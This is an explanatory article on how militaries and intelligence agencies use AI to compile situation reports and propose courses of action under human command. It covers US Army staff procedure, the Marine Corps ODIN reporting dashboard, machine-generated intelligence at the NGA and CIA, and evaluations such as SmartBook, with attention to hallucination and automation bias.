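# AI-written military reports and AI-proposed manoeuvres under human command

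## How a military staff reports, plans and decides

A military decision-support system is software that describes a situation, or offers options, to a person with the authority to decide. Armed forces have built such systems for decades. In the last few years they have begun adding language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text by predicting what comes next. Staff officers used to spend their days compiling reports and drafting proposals for what units should do next. The new tools take on both jobs, while a human officer keeps the authority to decide.

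Writing reports and proposing manoeuvres are both part of a staff routine much older than the software. That routine explains much about where a machine can help and where its mistakes could go unnoticed. Procedures differ between countries. This section describes American ones, mostly the Army's, because the US services publish theirs in detail.

### From the patrol to the headquarters

In an invented example, a brigade expects orders to cross a river. At 06:40 a patrol sees about ten armoured vehicles halted near the only road bridge, and soldiers working under the bridge. The patrol leader radios a spot report, a short message that a soldier sends on first contact with the enemy or on seeing anything else that matters. Its usual format is called SALUTE, for size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment. The Center for Initial Military Training teaches the spot report as one of a soldier's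 common tasks. The U.S. Marine Corps uses fixed formats because they make the flow of reports quicker and more accurate, according to its *Reconnaissance Reports Guide*, and it has separate formats for railways, tunnels and surf.

The battalion headquarters plots the sighting on its map and passes the message up. It also includes the sighting in its next situation report (SITREP), the regular report from a unit to its higher headquarters on where it is, what has happened, what it has and what it needs. The Army Study Guide's *Commander's Situation Report*, an unofficial copy for soldiers, gives a format with numbered lines. The operations line covers what the units did in the period, what they plan for the next 24 hours and how the enemy will probably react. The logistics line lists serious shortages. The intelligence line gives a brief overview and refers to any significant spot intelligence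 reports of the past 24 hours, so the patrol's message may appear there only as a reference.

Someone at brigade then reads the battalions' reports and writes one from them, and someone at division does the same with the brigades' reports. The patrol leader's "looks like they are fixing charges" can become "bridge prepared for demolition" at battalion and "enemy will deny the central crossing" at division. This can happen without anyone lying, because qualifiers take up room and a busy officer cuts them first.

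Intelligence officers report in parallel. Their intelligence summary covers a fixed period and describes the enemy's situation, operations and capabilities, along with weather and terrain. One older set of Army procedures calls for summaries with information as of 02:00 and 14:00, delivered within two hours. Under the same procedures, a spot report goes out immediately with the highest precedence, "flash". The after-action report, which comes last, records what a unit meant to do, what happened, why, and what the unit should change. It serves training and later plans more than the fight in progress.

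In this process, AI is first used to compile these reports. Software reads the incoming messages and drafts the situation report or summary, and an officer checks it. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, tried something close to this at Tampere University in Finland. They asked Microsoft Copilot, a commercial assistant that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, to summarise a handbook, a handbook passage and a mission report. They judged that it did well and kept the essential points through several changes of length and format. This is their impression from three documents and a model now several generations old, so it supports little more than the view that summarising is a natural task for the technology. It doesn't show how often a summary would drop a qualifier like the patrol leader's.

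### The seven steps

Army staffs use the military decision-making process (MDMP) to get from reports to orders. They analyse a mission, develop and compare courses of action, and turn the commander's choice into orders. A course of action (COA) is one possible plan for which units do what, where, when and why. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, stresses that the process exists to create the conditions in which commanders can decide well. Its outline has long been stable, and the same seven steps already appear on the cover of an older manual, the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*. The account below follows the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), with the river crossing as the example.

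1. Receipt of mission. Division's order to cross arrives. The operations section alerts the staff, which gathers maps, orders and its running estimates, the lists of current facts and assumptions that each section keeps. The commander divides up the available time, and the headquarters sends a first warning order so that the battalions can start to prepare before a plan exists.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the higher order requires, what the brigade has, and what enemy, terrain and weather allow. The patrol's sighting enters the plan here. The step ends with a mission statement, a second warning order and the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired end of the operation, which subordinates use to judge what to do when the plan no longer fits.
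3. COA development. The staff drafts several plans, each with a sketch and a written statement. It might propose to rush the bridge before the charges are ready, to cross at a ford further north, or to wait for engineers to lay a bridge of their own.
4. COA analysis. Officers war-game each plan, move by move, against the enemy's likely responses and note where it breaks down.
5. COA comparison. The staff rates the plans against criteria and usually sets the results out in a matrix.
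6. COA approval. The commander chooses.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the chosen plan up as an operation order, sends it down and hands it over to the people who will run the operation.

Suppose the commander picks the ford, with a feint at the bridge. The patrol's sighting then leads to an order for its battalion to keep the bridge under watch and report the moment the vehicles move.

A military staff uses a three-column table to move from a fact to a deduction to a recommendation. In the U.S. Army's example, the fact is that a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand. The deduction is that it can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The recommendation is to ask higher headquarters for 400,000 gallons more, and to draw a limit of advance in case the fuel does not come. A language model can easily fill in such a table, but the deduction depends on consumption rates and distances,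 and the table would read just as smoothly if one of those figures were wrong.

Comparing plans has a similar weakness. The Army wants the criteria to be measurable and fixed during mission analysis, before anyone has a favourite plan. One sample criterion counts casualties over the whole operation against a benchmark of 136, with fewer counting as an advantage. The executive officer, who runs the staff, normally proposes the weights for the criteria, and the commander adjusts them. These weights can matter more than anything else in the matrix. If the bridge plan ranks first on speed and second on casualties, and the ford plan ranks the other way round, equal weights produce a tie and any other weights decide which plan ranks higher. When software ranks the plans, it is therefore worth asking who set the weights and whether the commander saw them.

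Headquarters want machines to help mainly because all of this takes time. As a rule the commander leaves at least two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units. If a mission starts 24 hours after a brigade receives it, the brigade has eight hours for its own plan, and a battalion that applies the rule to the remaining sixteen has a little over five. Hammel, in *The 7-Step Model*, an Army monograph, defends the process but concedes that executing every step takes significant time. Some critics prefer approaches closer to how experienced people decide under pressure, which is to recognise a familiar kind of situation and act on the first workable option. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) records that units short of time often skip steps, and that most trainers at the Army's combat training centres think this makes matters worse. Division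 staffs also keep planning throughout execution, either repeating the full steps or using a shorter procedure, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026). A tool that drafts a plan in minutes is therefore appealing, provided that checking the draft takes less time than writing it would have.

### Five tests of a plan

COA development is the second step where AI is used, this time to propose the manoeuvre. Every plan, whether a person or an AI drafts it, has to pass five screening tests before the staff war-games it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned gives the Army's definitions of these tests, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* has shorter versions of the same five.

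A feasible plan can work with the time, space and resources available. If the brigade needs ten hours to reach the ford and division allows eight, the ford plan is not feasible. An acceptable plan is worth the losses it is likely to bring. Rushing the bridge might succeed and still be unacceptable if it would destroy the leading battalion. A suitable plan accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent and guidance. Shelling the ten vehicles from the near bank could be quick and use few resources, but it would be unsuitable because division asked for a crossing.

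Options are distinguishable if they differ significantly, for instance in their scheme of manoeuvre or their use of reserves. Two plans to cross at the ford that differ only in which company goes first count as one plan. A plan is complete if it covers the whole task, including how the supporting and supply efforts make the main effort possible. A plan to get the brigade across the river is incomplete if it leaves out how fuel will follow.

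Feasibility is largely arithmetic, so a program can check much of it if the data are right. Judging suitability requires interpreting the commander's purpose, and judging acceptability requires knowing how much loss the commander will bear. Distinguishability is easy to overlook because it applies to the set of options rather than to any single plan. The Center warns staffs against the common mistake of developing one good plan and surrounding it with throwaways so that the commander seems to have a choice. A generator that produces ten variants in a minute can also give the commander only the appearance of a choice, without anyone intending it.

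### Who drafts and who decides

Staff officers collect information, make calculations, draft orders and recommend courses of action. They have no authority over the battalions and send orders in the commander's name. After the staff presents the courses of action, the commander selects from them, modifies them or rejects them all. If the commander rejects them all, the staff begins again. By long-standing principle, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. If a ford turns out to be too deep to cross, the commander is responsible, even if a captain in the engineer section supplied the depth.

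At the end of mission analysis, the commander issues planning guidance that lists options for the staff to examine and rules out others. While the staff analyses the mission, the commander also analyses it separately, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned values because it gives the commander a frame of reference for assessing the staff's work quickly. This separate analysis seems more important when a machine drafts the proposals. An officer who first meets the problem in the machine's draft has no earlier thinking to compare it with, and so is more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check a person's.

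A planning tool differs from the staff officer it replaces, even if nothing else changes on paper. A commander can ask a captain where the depth of a ford came from, and can relieve a captain who made it up. A user can ask a language model the same question, but the model generates new text in reply, which may not describe how it produced the first answer. Whether the tool still only advises depends on more than whose name is on the order, and has to be tested separately.

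### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole text is then a product of these single steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

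After "the bridge is", a model might give "intact" a probability of 0.3, "destroyed" 0.2 and "closed" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are made up). Developers train the model to produce these probabilities by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the token that came next in the text becomes more likely. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers that follow instructions and that people rate as helpful.

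The random choice is one reason the same request can produce different answers. When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day, its list of documents suitable for summarising had changed for no apparent reason. They consider this inconsistency a major concern for any military use. Two officers with identical inputs could send their superiors different situation reports.

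The model's training ends at some date, so it has no information about this morning's patrol. Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model passages from a chosen set of documents, so it can base its answer on them and cite them. In a common design, software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then continues the text as before.

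This helps a good deal, but it can fail in two ways. The search may miss the right passage or return an outdated one, such as a report from before the bridge was mined. Or the search may work and the model may still misstate the passage. A citation shows the reader where to look but does not guarantee that the sentence agrees with the source.

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that its sources do not support. It can occur when the model is working normally, because training rewards likely text, which is often true but need not be. Where the sources lack information, the model still produces likely text, which in a fixed-format document means a normal-looking entry. If no unit has reported its ammunition, for example, the model may still fill in the ammunition line with a reasonable figure. Developers can train models to leave such lines blank or mark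 them unknown, which reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. An invented entry reads like the entries around it, so the officer checking the draft has to go back to the sources.

### Other software sold as AI

Vendors use the word AI for at least two other technologies that do different work. Image recognition, which is trained on many labelled examples, assigns labels to pictures. For a drone photograph of the bridge, it might return a box around a shape, the label "tank" and a score of 0.87. Typical errors are missing a vehicle or mislabelling a tractor. Optimisation software searches for the best solution to a problem that somebody has written down in numbers, such as finding the fastest set of routes to the ford that keeps every vehicle within its fuel and no road over its capacity. Given correct numbers, it can often show that no better solution exists, but if somebody entered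 the wrong road, its solution will be the best one for the wrong problem.

A single product may use image recognition to find vehicles, an optimiser to plan routes and a language model to write the paragraph that the commander reads. A buyer can infer little about one component from the accuracy of another. Johansson and Riihonen found that many supposed uses of language models, such as target recognition and missile guidance, are tasks for other kinds of machine learning. In logistics, they saw a place for language models in answering questions and writing documents, but doubted that these models add much to the inventory tools that armies already have.

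Computer aids for planning are also much older than language models. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), from South Korea's defence establishment and universities, review them in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations*. Early systems applied rules that experts had written from doctrine. Users could follow their reasoning, which the review describes as essential in military work. Later systems learned to produce outputs directly from raw data, which made them fast but hard to explain. Park, Shim and Kim propose an architecture that would combine these approaches with newer AI, using a language model to interpret the operation plan during mission analysis. They note that public evaluations of complete systems of this kind are scarce.

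The best-known American forerunner is probably Deep Green, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in the late 2000s. A commander was meant to sketch options on a digital map, which software would turn into plans. The software would then simulate many ways the fight could develop and use incoming reports to re-estimate which were becoming more likely. Deep Green did not depend on a large language model, which accepts the order and the patrol's report as officers wrote them. Its simulations needed units, terrain and actions entered as structured data.

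## The Marine Corps' automated situation reports

Since 7 July 2026, every Marine unit has had to file its operational situation reports through one application, the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN). ODIN runs inside Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled command-and-control platform. Previously, units sent written documents up the chain of command, and each headquarters rewrote what it received. Units now fill in fields, and software combines the entries on a dashboard. Like Deep Green, ODIN works on structured data.

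Two official documents describe the change. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026), a message to the whole service signed on 22 June, is the binding one. A day later, the U.S. Marine Corps (2026) issued a press release that makes larger claims but gives less detail. Most press coverage, including DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs* (2026), is based on these two documents.

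### From documents to data fields

ODIN is meant to replace work that was slow and often clerical. War on the Rocks' *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Marine Corps* (2024) describes Marines who compiled manning figures on whiteboards, typed in training records by hand, and pasted screenshots of weather forecasts into the commander's weekly briefing. Situation reports drew on material like this.

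Under the new routine, Marines enter some of the data, and some comes automatically from existing Marine Corps databases. According to the U.S. Marine Corps press release, the software then gathers information "such as personnel status, equipment readiness, and logistics posture" into a central dashboard that it updates continuously. Higher-level commanders see the result, and adjacent units can share data directly. The Marine Corps also wants the data to meet the Joint Staff's requirements so that combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run American operations in each region, can use it.

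Neither document lists the fields, names the Marine in each unit who fills them in, or specifies who may see which data. Commanders had to activate their Maven licences and designate key personnel, and a separate task order was to give the detailed instructions. The U.S. Marine Corps message keeps the old order on situation reports in force until a revised one appears, so the service changed the tool before it finished rewriting the rules for what goes into the report.

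Two other kinds of report have changed little. Active units still send after-action reports to Training and Education Command within 30 days of an operation, a deployment or a major exercise. Reserve units have 60 days, which gives them two drill periods to write and review the report. Each unit also still sends the History Division a command chronology, its record for the service's historians, as a single PDF with a signed cover page. Units in combat may have to send one every month.

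C4ISRNET's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* reported that ODIN would also replace after-action reviews, but nothing in the message supports this. The message is also hard to reconcile with the press release, in which the Marine Corps announced "a definitive end to manual, document-centric reporting". Marines will still write documents about what happened and why, and their superiors will often read them weeks later, when the operation is over.

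Units also report urgent news separately. According to Semper Admin, an online guide to Marine Corps orders, they have 15 minutes to report an event of national interest to the National Military Command Center and 30 minutes to report other serious incidents to the Marine Corps Operations Center. A unit that is unsure whether an event qualifies should report it anyway. The ODIN message doesn't change these reports, so a commander presumably wouldn't first learn of an attack from the dashboard.

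### What the AI does

The press release credits artificial intelligence with one task, aggregating the data. A spreadsheet could do the simplest form of that task without AI. Suppose the brigade at the river has three battalions with 45 vehicles each, and they report 38, 41 and 35 ready to move. The dashboard would show 114 of 135, or 84%.

AI could also recognise that two databases use different names for the same truck, flag an entry that looks wrong, or let a commander ask a question in ordinary words. The Marine Corps may have built some of these functions into ODIN, but neither document describes them. The binding message doesn't mention AI. It lists "custom report generation" among ODIN's functions, which could mean that a language model writes paragraphs from the data, or only that a user picks some columns and prints them.

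The documents do not show that a language model writes any part of a Marine situation report. The *USMC GenAI Workshop Agenda* (2026), from the U.S. Marine Corps, is weak evidence that none does. It lists dozens of talks for a March 2026 workshop on generative AI (AI that produces text or images), including talks on tools for writing requirements documents, sorting requests for information and supporting recruiters, but none on ODIN. However, several slots list speakers without titles, and a workshop agenda would not necessarily cover every generative AI tool the service uses.

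The Pentagon does offer language models for report writing elsewhere. GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform, gives staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a tool on that platform that lets staff build their own AI assistants without writing code, such as one that generates after-action reports. A Marine unit could therefore have Gemini draft its after-action report while its situation report consists of numbers compiled without a language model.

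Dashboards and generated reports go wrong in different ways. A program that totals vehicle counts won't add vehicles that don't exist, but its total will be wrong if a battalion entered a wrong figure, entered nothing, or last updated its figure yesterday. Officers should therefore check a dashboard's inputs and their age, and check a generated report for hallucinations.

### What three rewritings lose

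The main argument for structured entry is that details disappear when people summarise summaries. A second invented example shows how fast. A battalion's report contains an important detail, and three headquarters in turn write a new report from the one below. Each keeps any given important detail 95% of the time. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that the detail reaches the top is

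$$0.95\times0.95\times0.95=0.95^3\approx0.857$$

or about 86%. Of twenty important details, about seventeen arrive. The chance that five particular details all arrive is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%, so a commander who needs all five to understand the situation will lack at least one more often than not. The table shows how the result depends on the care that each headquarters takes.

| Kept at each rewriting | After one | After two | After three |
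|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |

The 95% figure is made up, and the Marine Corps has published no measurement of how much its old reports lost. The losses at each headquarters are also probably not independent, because officers share training and habits and so tend to drop the same things. In the extreme case, every headquarters would cut the same 5% of details, and 95% would reach the top instead of 86%, but the missing details would all be of one kind. If officers habitually cut qualifiers, the senior commander would get all the facts with no sign of which were uncertain.

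Some loss is also intended. A division commander cannot read everything that every platoon has noticed, and part of a headquarters' job is to filter it. The example counts only details that the commander would have wanted.

In a structured system, the battalion enters a value once and the software copies it unchanged to every level. If the division commander doubts the brigade's total of 114 vehicles, a well-designed dashboard can show the three figures that make it up. With a narrative report, the commander would have to call the officer who wrote it.

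The same property preserves mistakes. If the second battalion types 14 instead of 41, the brigade's total falls to 87 of 135, or 64%, and every headquarters sees the wrong figure at once. Under the old routine, a brigade officer who had visited the battalion that morning might have noticed the error while writing the sentence. A range check would miss it because 14 is a possible number, but a check against the previous day's entry would probably catch it, if the designers had included one.

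### What has no field

Structured entry protects information that fits the form, but it can completely remove anything the form's designer did not expect. The patrol leader at the river said that the enemy soldiers looked as if they were fixing charges under the bridge. A field for the state of the bridge might offer "intact", "prepared for demolition" and "destroyed". Whichever value the battalion picks, the report loses the patrol leader's uncertainty at the first step, before any headquarters rewrites it.

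Designers can add a field for confidence, much as intelligence officers have long graded reports with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. This works for doubts that somebody foresaw, but less well for context, such as a battalion whose vehicles are all ready but whose drivers have been awake for 30 hours, or a company that reports full strength a day after losing its commander. The usual remedy is a box for remarks. But remarks are narrative, and if twelve battalions write them, a person or a program has to summarise all twelve sets. This brings back the loss of information that the form was meant to prevent, in the part of the report that most needs judgement. The Marine Corps doesn't say in its public documents whether ODIN has such a box.

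How much this matters depends on the subject. The three examples in the press release, personnel, equipment and logistics, all describe a unit's own state and suit a form well. Even there, someone has to decide what each category includes. If one battalion counts a truck with a broken radio as ready and another doesn't, the total mixes two definitions. The enemy's intentions suit a form much less well. The Army's situation report format has a line for how the enemy will probably react, and no menu of choices could replace the sentence a good officer would write there.

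The Marine Corps' readiness reports, which cover whether units could carry out their missions, already combine ratings for resources and training with commanders' narratives and assessments, as Semper Admin describes. Headquarters can use the ratings to compare a hundred units, and a commander can use the narrative to explain why a unit with a good rating is in trouble. A situation report could work the same way, with numbers passed up unchanged and one short paragraph by the commander that higher headquarters can read in the original.

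### A spot report in 90 seconds

The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force embeds technical experts in military units to help them adopt generative AI, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). One of its two leaders, Army Captain Ryan Hetrick, told a technology conference that his team had built an agent for a shorter report, called the Spot Report Agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a task by itself. Hetrick said it cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

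The team built the tool for the White House task force on the 2026 football World Cup, with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military, to give officials more time to coordinate their response to events. The agent probably uses a language model, since the team's own task force exists to spread generative AI, but MeriTalk does not name the model or the platform.

If Hetrick's figures are right, each report takes 18.5 minutes less, and the process is about thirteen times as fast. He did not say how many reports there were or how they were timed. It is unclear whether the 90 seconds include the time a person needs to read the draft and check it against the original information. If a careful check took another five minutes (an invented figure), the whole process would take six and a half minutes and be about three times as fast as before, which would still be a good result.

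Hetrick gave no figure for accuracy, although the purpose of a spot report is to get a few facts right. If the agent puts an incident at the wrong stadium gate, the responders may lose more time than the tool saved. To test its accuracy, officers and the agent could each write reports from the same notes on, say, 200 past incidents, and a third person could count the wrong, missing or invented fields in each report. If the officers made as many mistakes as the agent, the case for the tool would be strong.

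Other officials have described the benefits of AI-written reports in the same terms. Hetrick also said that an agent his team built while working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of having AI draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. His figure is closer to an illustration than a measurement, because he was describing what he would ask of the tool. Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official quoted by Collins, came closest to making a claim about quality. He said a short-staffed team had told him that its AI-assisted report to Congress was the best it had written in five years, though the team was judging its own work.

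### The officer who no longer writes

Saving time is still a serious argument for automating the reports. Jonathan Hudgins, an Air Force reserve officer who works for Google Public Sector, told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that service members have to fit administrative tasks into the same eight or twelve hours as their main jobs. Google sells the Pentagon one of the tools that would reduce this work, but most people who have worked on a staff would probably agree with him. A captain who spends two hours each evening merging other people's paragraphs has less time to plan, inspect or sleep.

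The other large benefit is that commanders share the same picture. If three headquarters in a chain each take two hours over a written report, the commander at the top reads about a battalion as it was six hours ago, while the brigade works from newer information. Two commanders can then disagree because their reports differ in age. On a dashboard, they see the same entries at the same time. They also see the same errors, and can no longer find them by noticing that separate reports contradict each other.

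Combining the data also creates a security problem. MeriTalk recounts a hypothetical military case from Garrett Lee, who sells security software for Broadcom. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. When someone asks which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, the system produces a list of weak points that no single document contained. The same risk applies directly to a dashboard that combines personnel, equipment and logistics data for a whole service.

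The objection to automation is mainly that writing a report makes an officer work out what is going on. A logistics officer who has to write "we can move until noon tomorrow" must first find the fuel figure, estimate consumption and ask what the brigade plans to do. The officer can approve a fuel figure from a database without doing any of this. The figure may be more accurate than before, but the headquarters may understand less about its own position because nobody has drawn a conclusion from it.

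Much of the old writing, however, involved little thought. Officers learn little about the weather by pasting in a screenshot of the forecast, and merging four battalions' paragraphs late at night can be mechanical. So the objection applies to the assessment, where an officer says what the facts mean, but hardly to the compiling. Automation could even help the assessment if officers spend the saved hours on it. But they could as easily spend them on more reports, since higher headquarters tend to ask for more when reports take less work to produce.

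This objection applies more strongly to a tool that drafts prose than to a dashboard. A commander can see that a dashboard contains no conclusion, and has to ask somebody for one if they want it. A generated report already contains a conclusion in good staff prose, and the officer who signs it may never have reached that conclusion independently.

### Use since July

The Marines have, at least formally, replaced their manual process for situation reports with the Maven application, according to Terrill of Military Times. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training summit in August, but that figure covers the whole platform, not just ODIN. They are a small part of the service, though a unit may need only a few people to file its reports.

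Every unit had to use ODIN from 7 July, but according to Terrill, the service's Maven licence covered only certain commands until 1 October, and only on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information. A new licence now covers all commands, including the reserves, on any network they are authorised to use. Terrill does not make clear how units outside the old licence filed their reports over the summer. If they sent their figures to a headquarters with access for someone there to type in, the process still included one of the copying steps that ODIN was supposed to remove.

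Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of how many hours ODIN saves or how accurate its figures are. The equipment figures would not be hard to check. Inspectors could visit a sample of motor pools without warning, count the working vehicles, and compare the count with that morning's dashboard figure.

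## Intelligence reports written by machine at the NGA and the CIA

Intelligence reports are harder to check than a unit's vehicle figures, which an inspector can confirm by counting vehicles. They describe people who are usually trying to hide what they are doing, and their readers rarely see the evidence behind them. The NGA and the CIA have nevertheless announced that machines produce some of their intelligence with no human author.

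### The NGA's label

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and other imagery. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that the agency now puts a standard frame around some products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know when no person had touched what they were reading, so they could ask more questions. He suggested that the NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely.

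The label is more specific than "no human hands". It includes a matrix showing whether a machine did the exploitation of the image (working out what it shows) or the dissemination (sending out the result). Readers depend on the software's judgement if it decided that a shape is a missile launcher, but on the analyst's if the software only distributed the analyst's finding. The NGA did not release the label's full text, so it is unclear whether readers also learn how often the software is right.

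The AI behind these products is probably image recognition. In a talk published as Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth said the agency specialises in computer vision, which he contrasted with language models. Experienced analysts label the training data. He compared the task with that of an airport camera, where a traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture. The NGA looks for objects that fill about 0.00002%, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise. That would be 20 pixels in an image of 100 million.

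The NGA has separately described preparing to give its analysts generative AI, so language models may write some of its text by now, but the 2025 label is not evidence that they do.

### The CIA's first AI report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on AI and national security. Accounts of the speech differ on how much the machine did. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says only that AI generated the report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays Politico's coverage, calls the report fully autonomous. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it may be the first with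 no human involvement.

None of these accounts gives the report's subject, sources, readers or model, or states whether an analyst checked it before it went out. A language model probably wrote it, since a report consists of text. It could have been a digest of foreign newspapers or an assessment of a hostile government's plans, which would be very different achievements. Defense One's account seems to place the report in 2025, but the exact date is unclear.

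Ellis expects the agency's analysis software to include AI "coworkers", within two years according to Semafor, and expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The coworkers won't do the analysts' thinking, he said, but will "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Drafting key judgments is less clerical than the other two tasks. Key judgments are the conclusions at the front of an assessment, and some readers read nothing else. An assistant that drafts them has done part of the thinking, even if an analyst then changes the wording.

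### From news articles to a cited report

The CIA has not published its method, but *SmartBook* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that compiles situation reports for intelligence analysts from news about Russia's war in Ukraine. The researchers came from several universities and the Army Research Laboratory, and DARPA paid for much of the work. The system is a series of small programs, with a language model at two of the steps.

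1. Collecting. The software gathers daily news summaries and sorts them into periods of two weeks.
2. Grouping by event. It clusters summaries that share distinctive words, and each cluster becomes a chapter. A small model writes a headline for the chapter, which the software then uses as a search query to find more articles.
3. Posing questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 reads articles from the cluster and writes strategic questions about the event, such as why one side acted and what could follow. The software requests several sets of questions and removes duplicates.
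4. Finding evidence. A second small model searches the articles for passages that answer each question. A third scores each passage from 0 to 1, and the software keeps the best five.
5. Drafting with citations. GPT-4 receives the question and the five passages, and writes a summary that cites them.
6. Review. An analyst reads the draft on a screen that links each claim to its source, and corrects or extends it.

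The grouping step uses simple arithmetic. A common version scores each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is elsewhere:

$$\text{score}(w,d)=\text{count}(w,d)\times\ln\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. In an invented set of 1,000 messages from the river crossing, "pontoon" appears in 10 messages and "enemy" in 800. If one message uses "pontoon" three times and "enemy" five times, "pontoon" scores $3\times\ln 100\approx13.8$ and "enemy" scores $5\times\ln 1.25\approx1.1$. The software would therefore group that message with others about pontoons. The score depends only on words, so the software would put a true report and a false one about the same pontoons in the same group.

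Steps 4 and 5 are a form of retrieval-augmented generation in which information outside the five passages can't reach the reader, however important it is.

### Ten analysts and one editor

Gangi Reddy and colleagues recruited ten people with one to ten years of experience in military intelligence reporting. Each explored the system freely, examining at least three questions in each of several chapters, then had a guided tour, an interview and a questionnaire. All ten agreed that the system would help analysts write situation reports, and eight agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. They said the main benefit was saving time and effort, though this was their impression and not a timed comparison. The researchers had found the participants through their own networks and had already consulted them on the design, which probably made their assessments more favourable.

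The interviews also showed that the analysts examined sources closely at first but relied less on such checks as they got used to the system. Checking less is reasonable if the early checks were a fair sample of the system's work, but it is also how automation bias would develop. When asked earlier how much control they wanted, six of the ten had preferred a hands-off role like reviewing a junior colleague's work.

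In other parts of the study, students with experience in language technology evaluated the text itself. They judged that at least 82% of 125 generated questions had some strategic value. They also rated 50 summaries for usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5, and SmartBook averaged 4.17, against 3.83 for a language model combined with web search. Because the evaluators were students, their scores don't measure how useful an intelligence officer would find the text.

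The results for citations are less encouraging. In the summaries, 97% of sentences had a citation, but the cited passages fully supported only 69.2% of sentences. About 35% of the citations were irrelevant to their sentence. A separate language model did this scoring and will have made some mistakes.

One expert analyst edited 94 summaries until they met professional standards, leaving 15% unchanged. Of the rest, more than half were missing information, the most common fault, and 18.6% contained inaccurate statements. The analyst's additions came to 49.6% of the text and deletions to 2.3%.

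The small share of deletions is a poor measure of accuracy, though the team presents it as a sign of quality. The web-search system in the same study wrote that both Russia and Ukraine had been using Iranian-made Shahed drones. An editor can correct that by deleting two words, but left uncorrected, it would give a commander a false picture of both armies.

### Later systems and tests

Newer projects follow the same basic design. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a system that also clusters documents, generates questions and drafts cited answers. It adds summaries at several levels and checks the quality of its own output. *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025) describes a similar tool for peacebuilding that draws on conflict databases and economic indicators as well as news. Its designers meant it to give analysts a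 preliminary view, not to replace them.

Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, made the most direct comparison with human work. He took 121 situation reports by humanitarian organisations on five disasters, and had two recent DeepSeek models write 261 reports on the same disasters from Twitter posts. He drew up a list of 15 kinds of information found in the human reports on one of the disasters, Cyclone Idai, such as casualties, access and funding. Other language models scored each item in each report as absent (0), partial (0.5) or present (1), and a report's completeness was the average of its scores.

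On Cyclone Idai, one judging model gave the best group of machine reports 0.827 and the human reports 0.821, a difference well within chance. The other three judges scored the human reports slightly higher. By this measure, the machine reports looked about as complete as the professional ones. But across the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5.4 to 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day, because the posts lacked most of those figures. The models had mostly not invented the numbers they did include, since 85 to 90% of them matched a number in the posts.

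The test put the models at a disadvantage, because they had at most 400 posts a day while aid organisations had staff on the ground. It still shows that a model can fill in every heading of a report when its sources lack the information the reader needs. The list of 15 items also has no entry for hedged or unconfirmed figures, so the completeness scores don't measure whether the machine-written reports left out such caveats.

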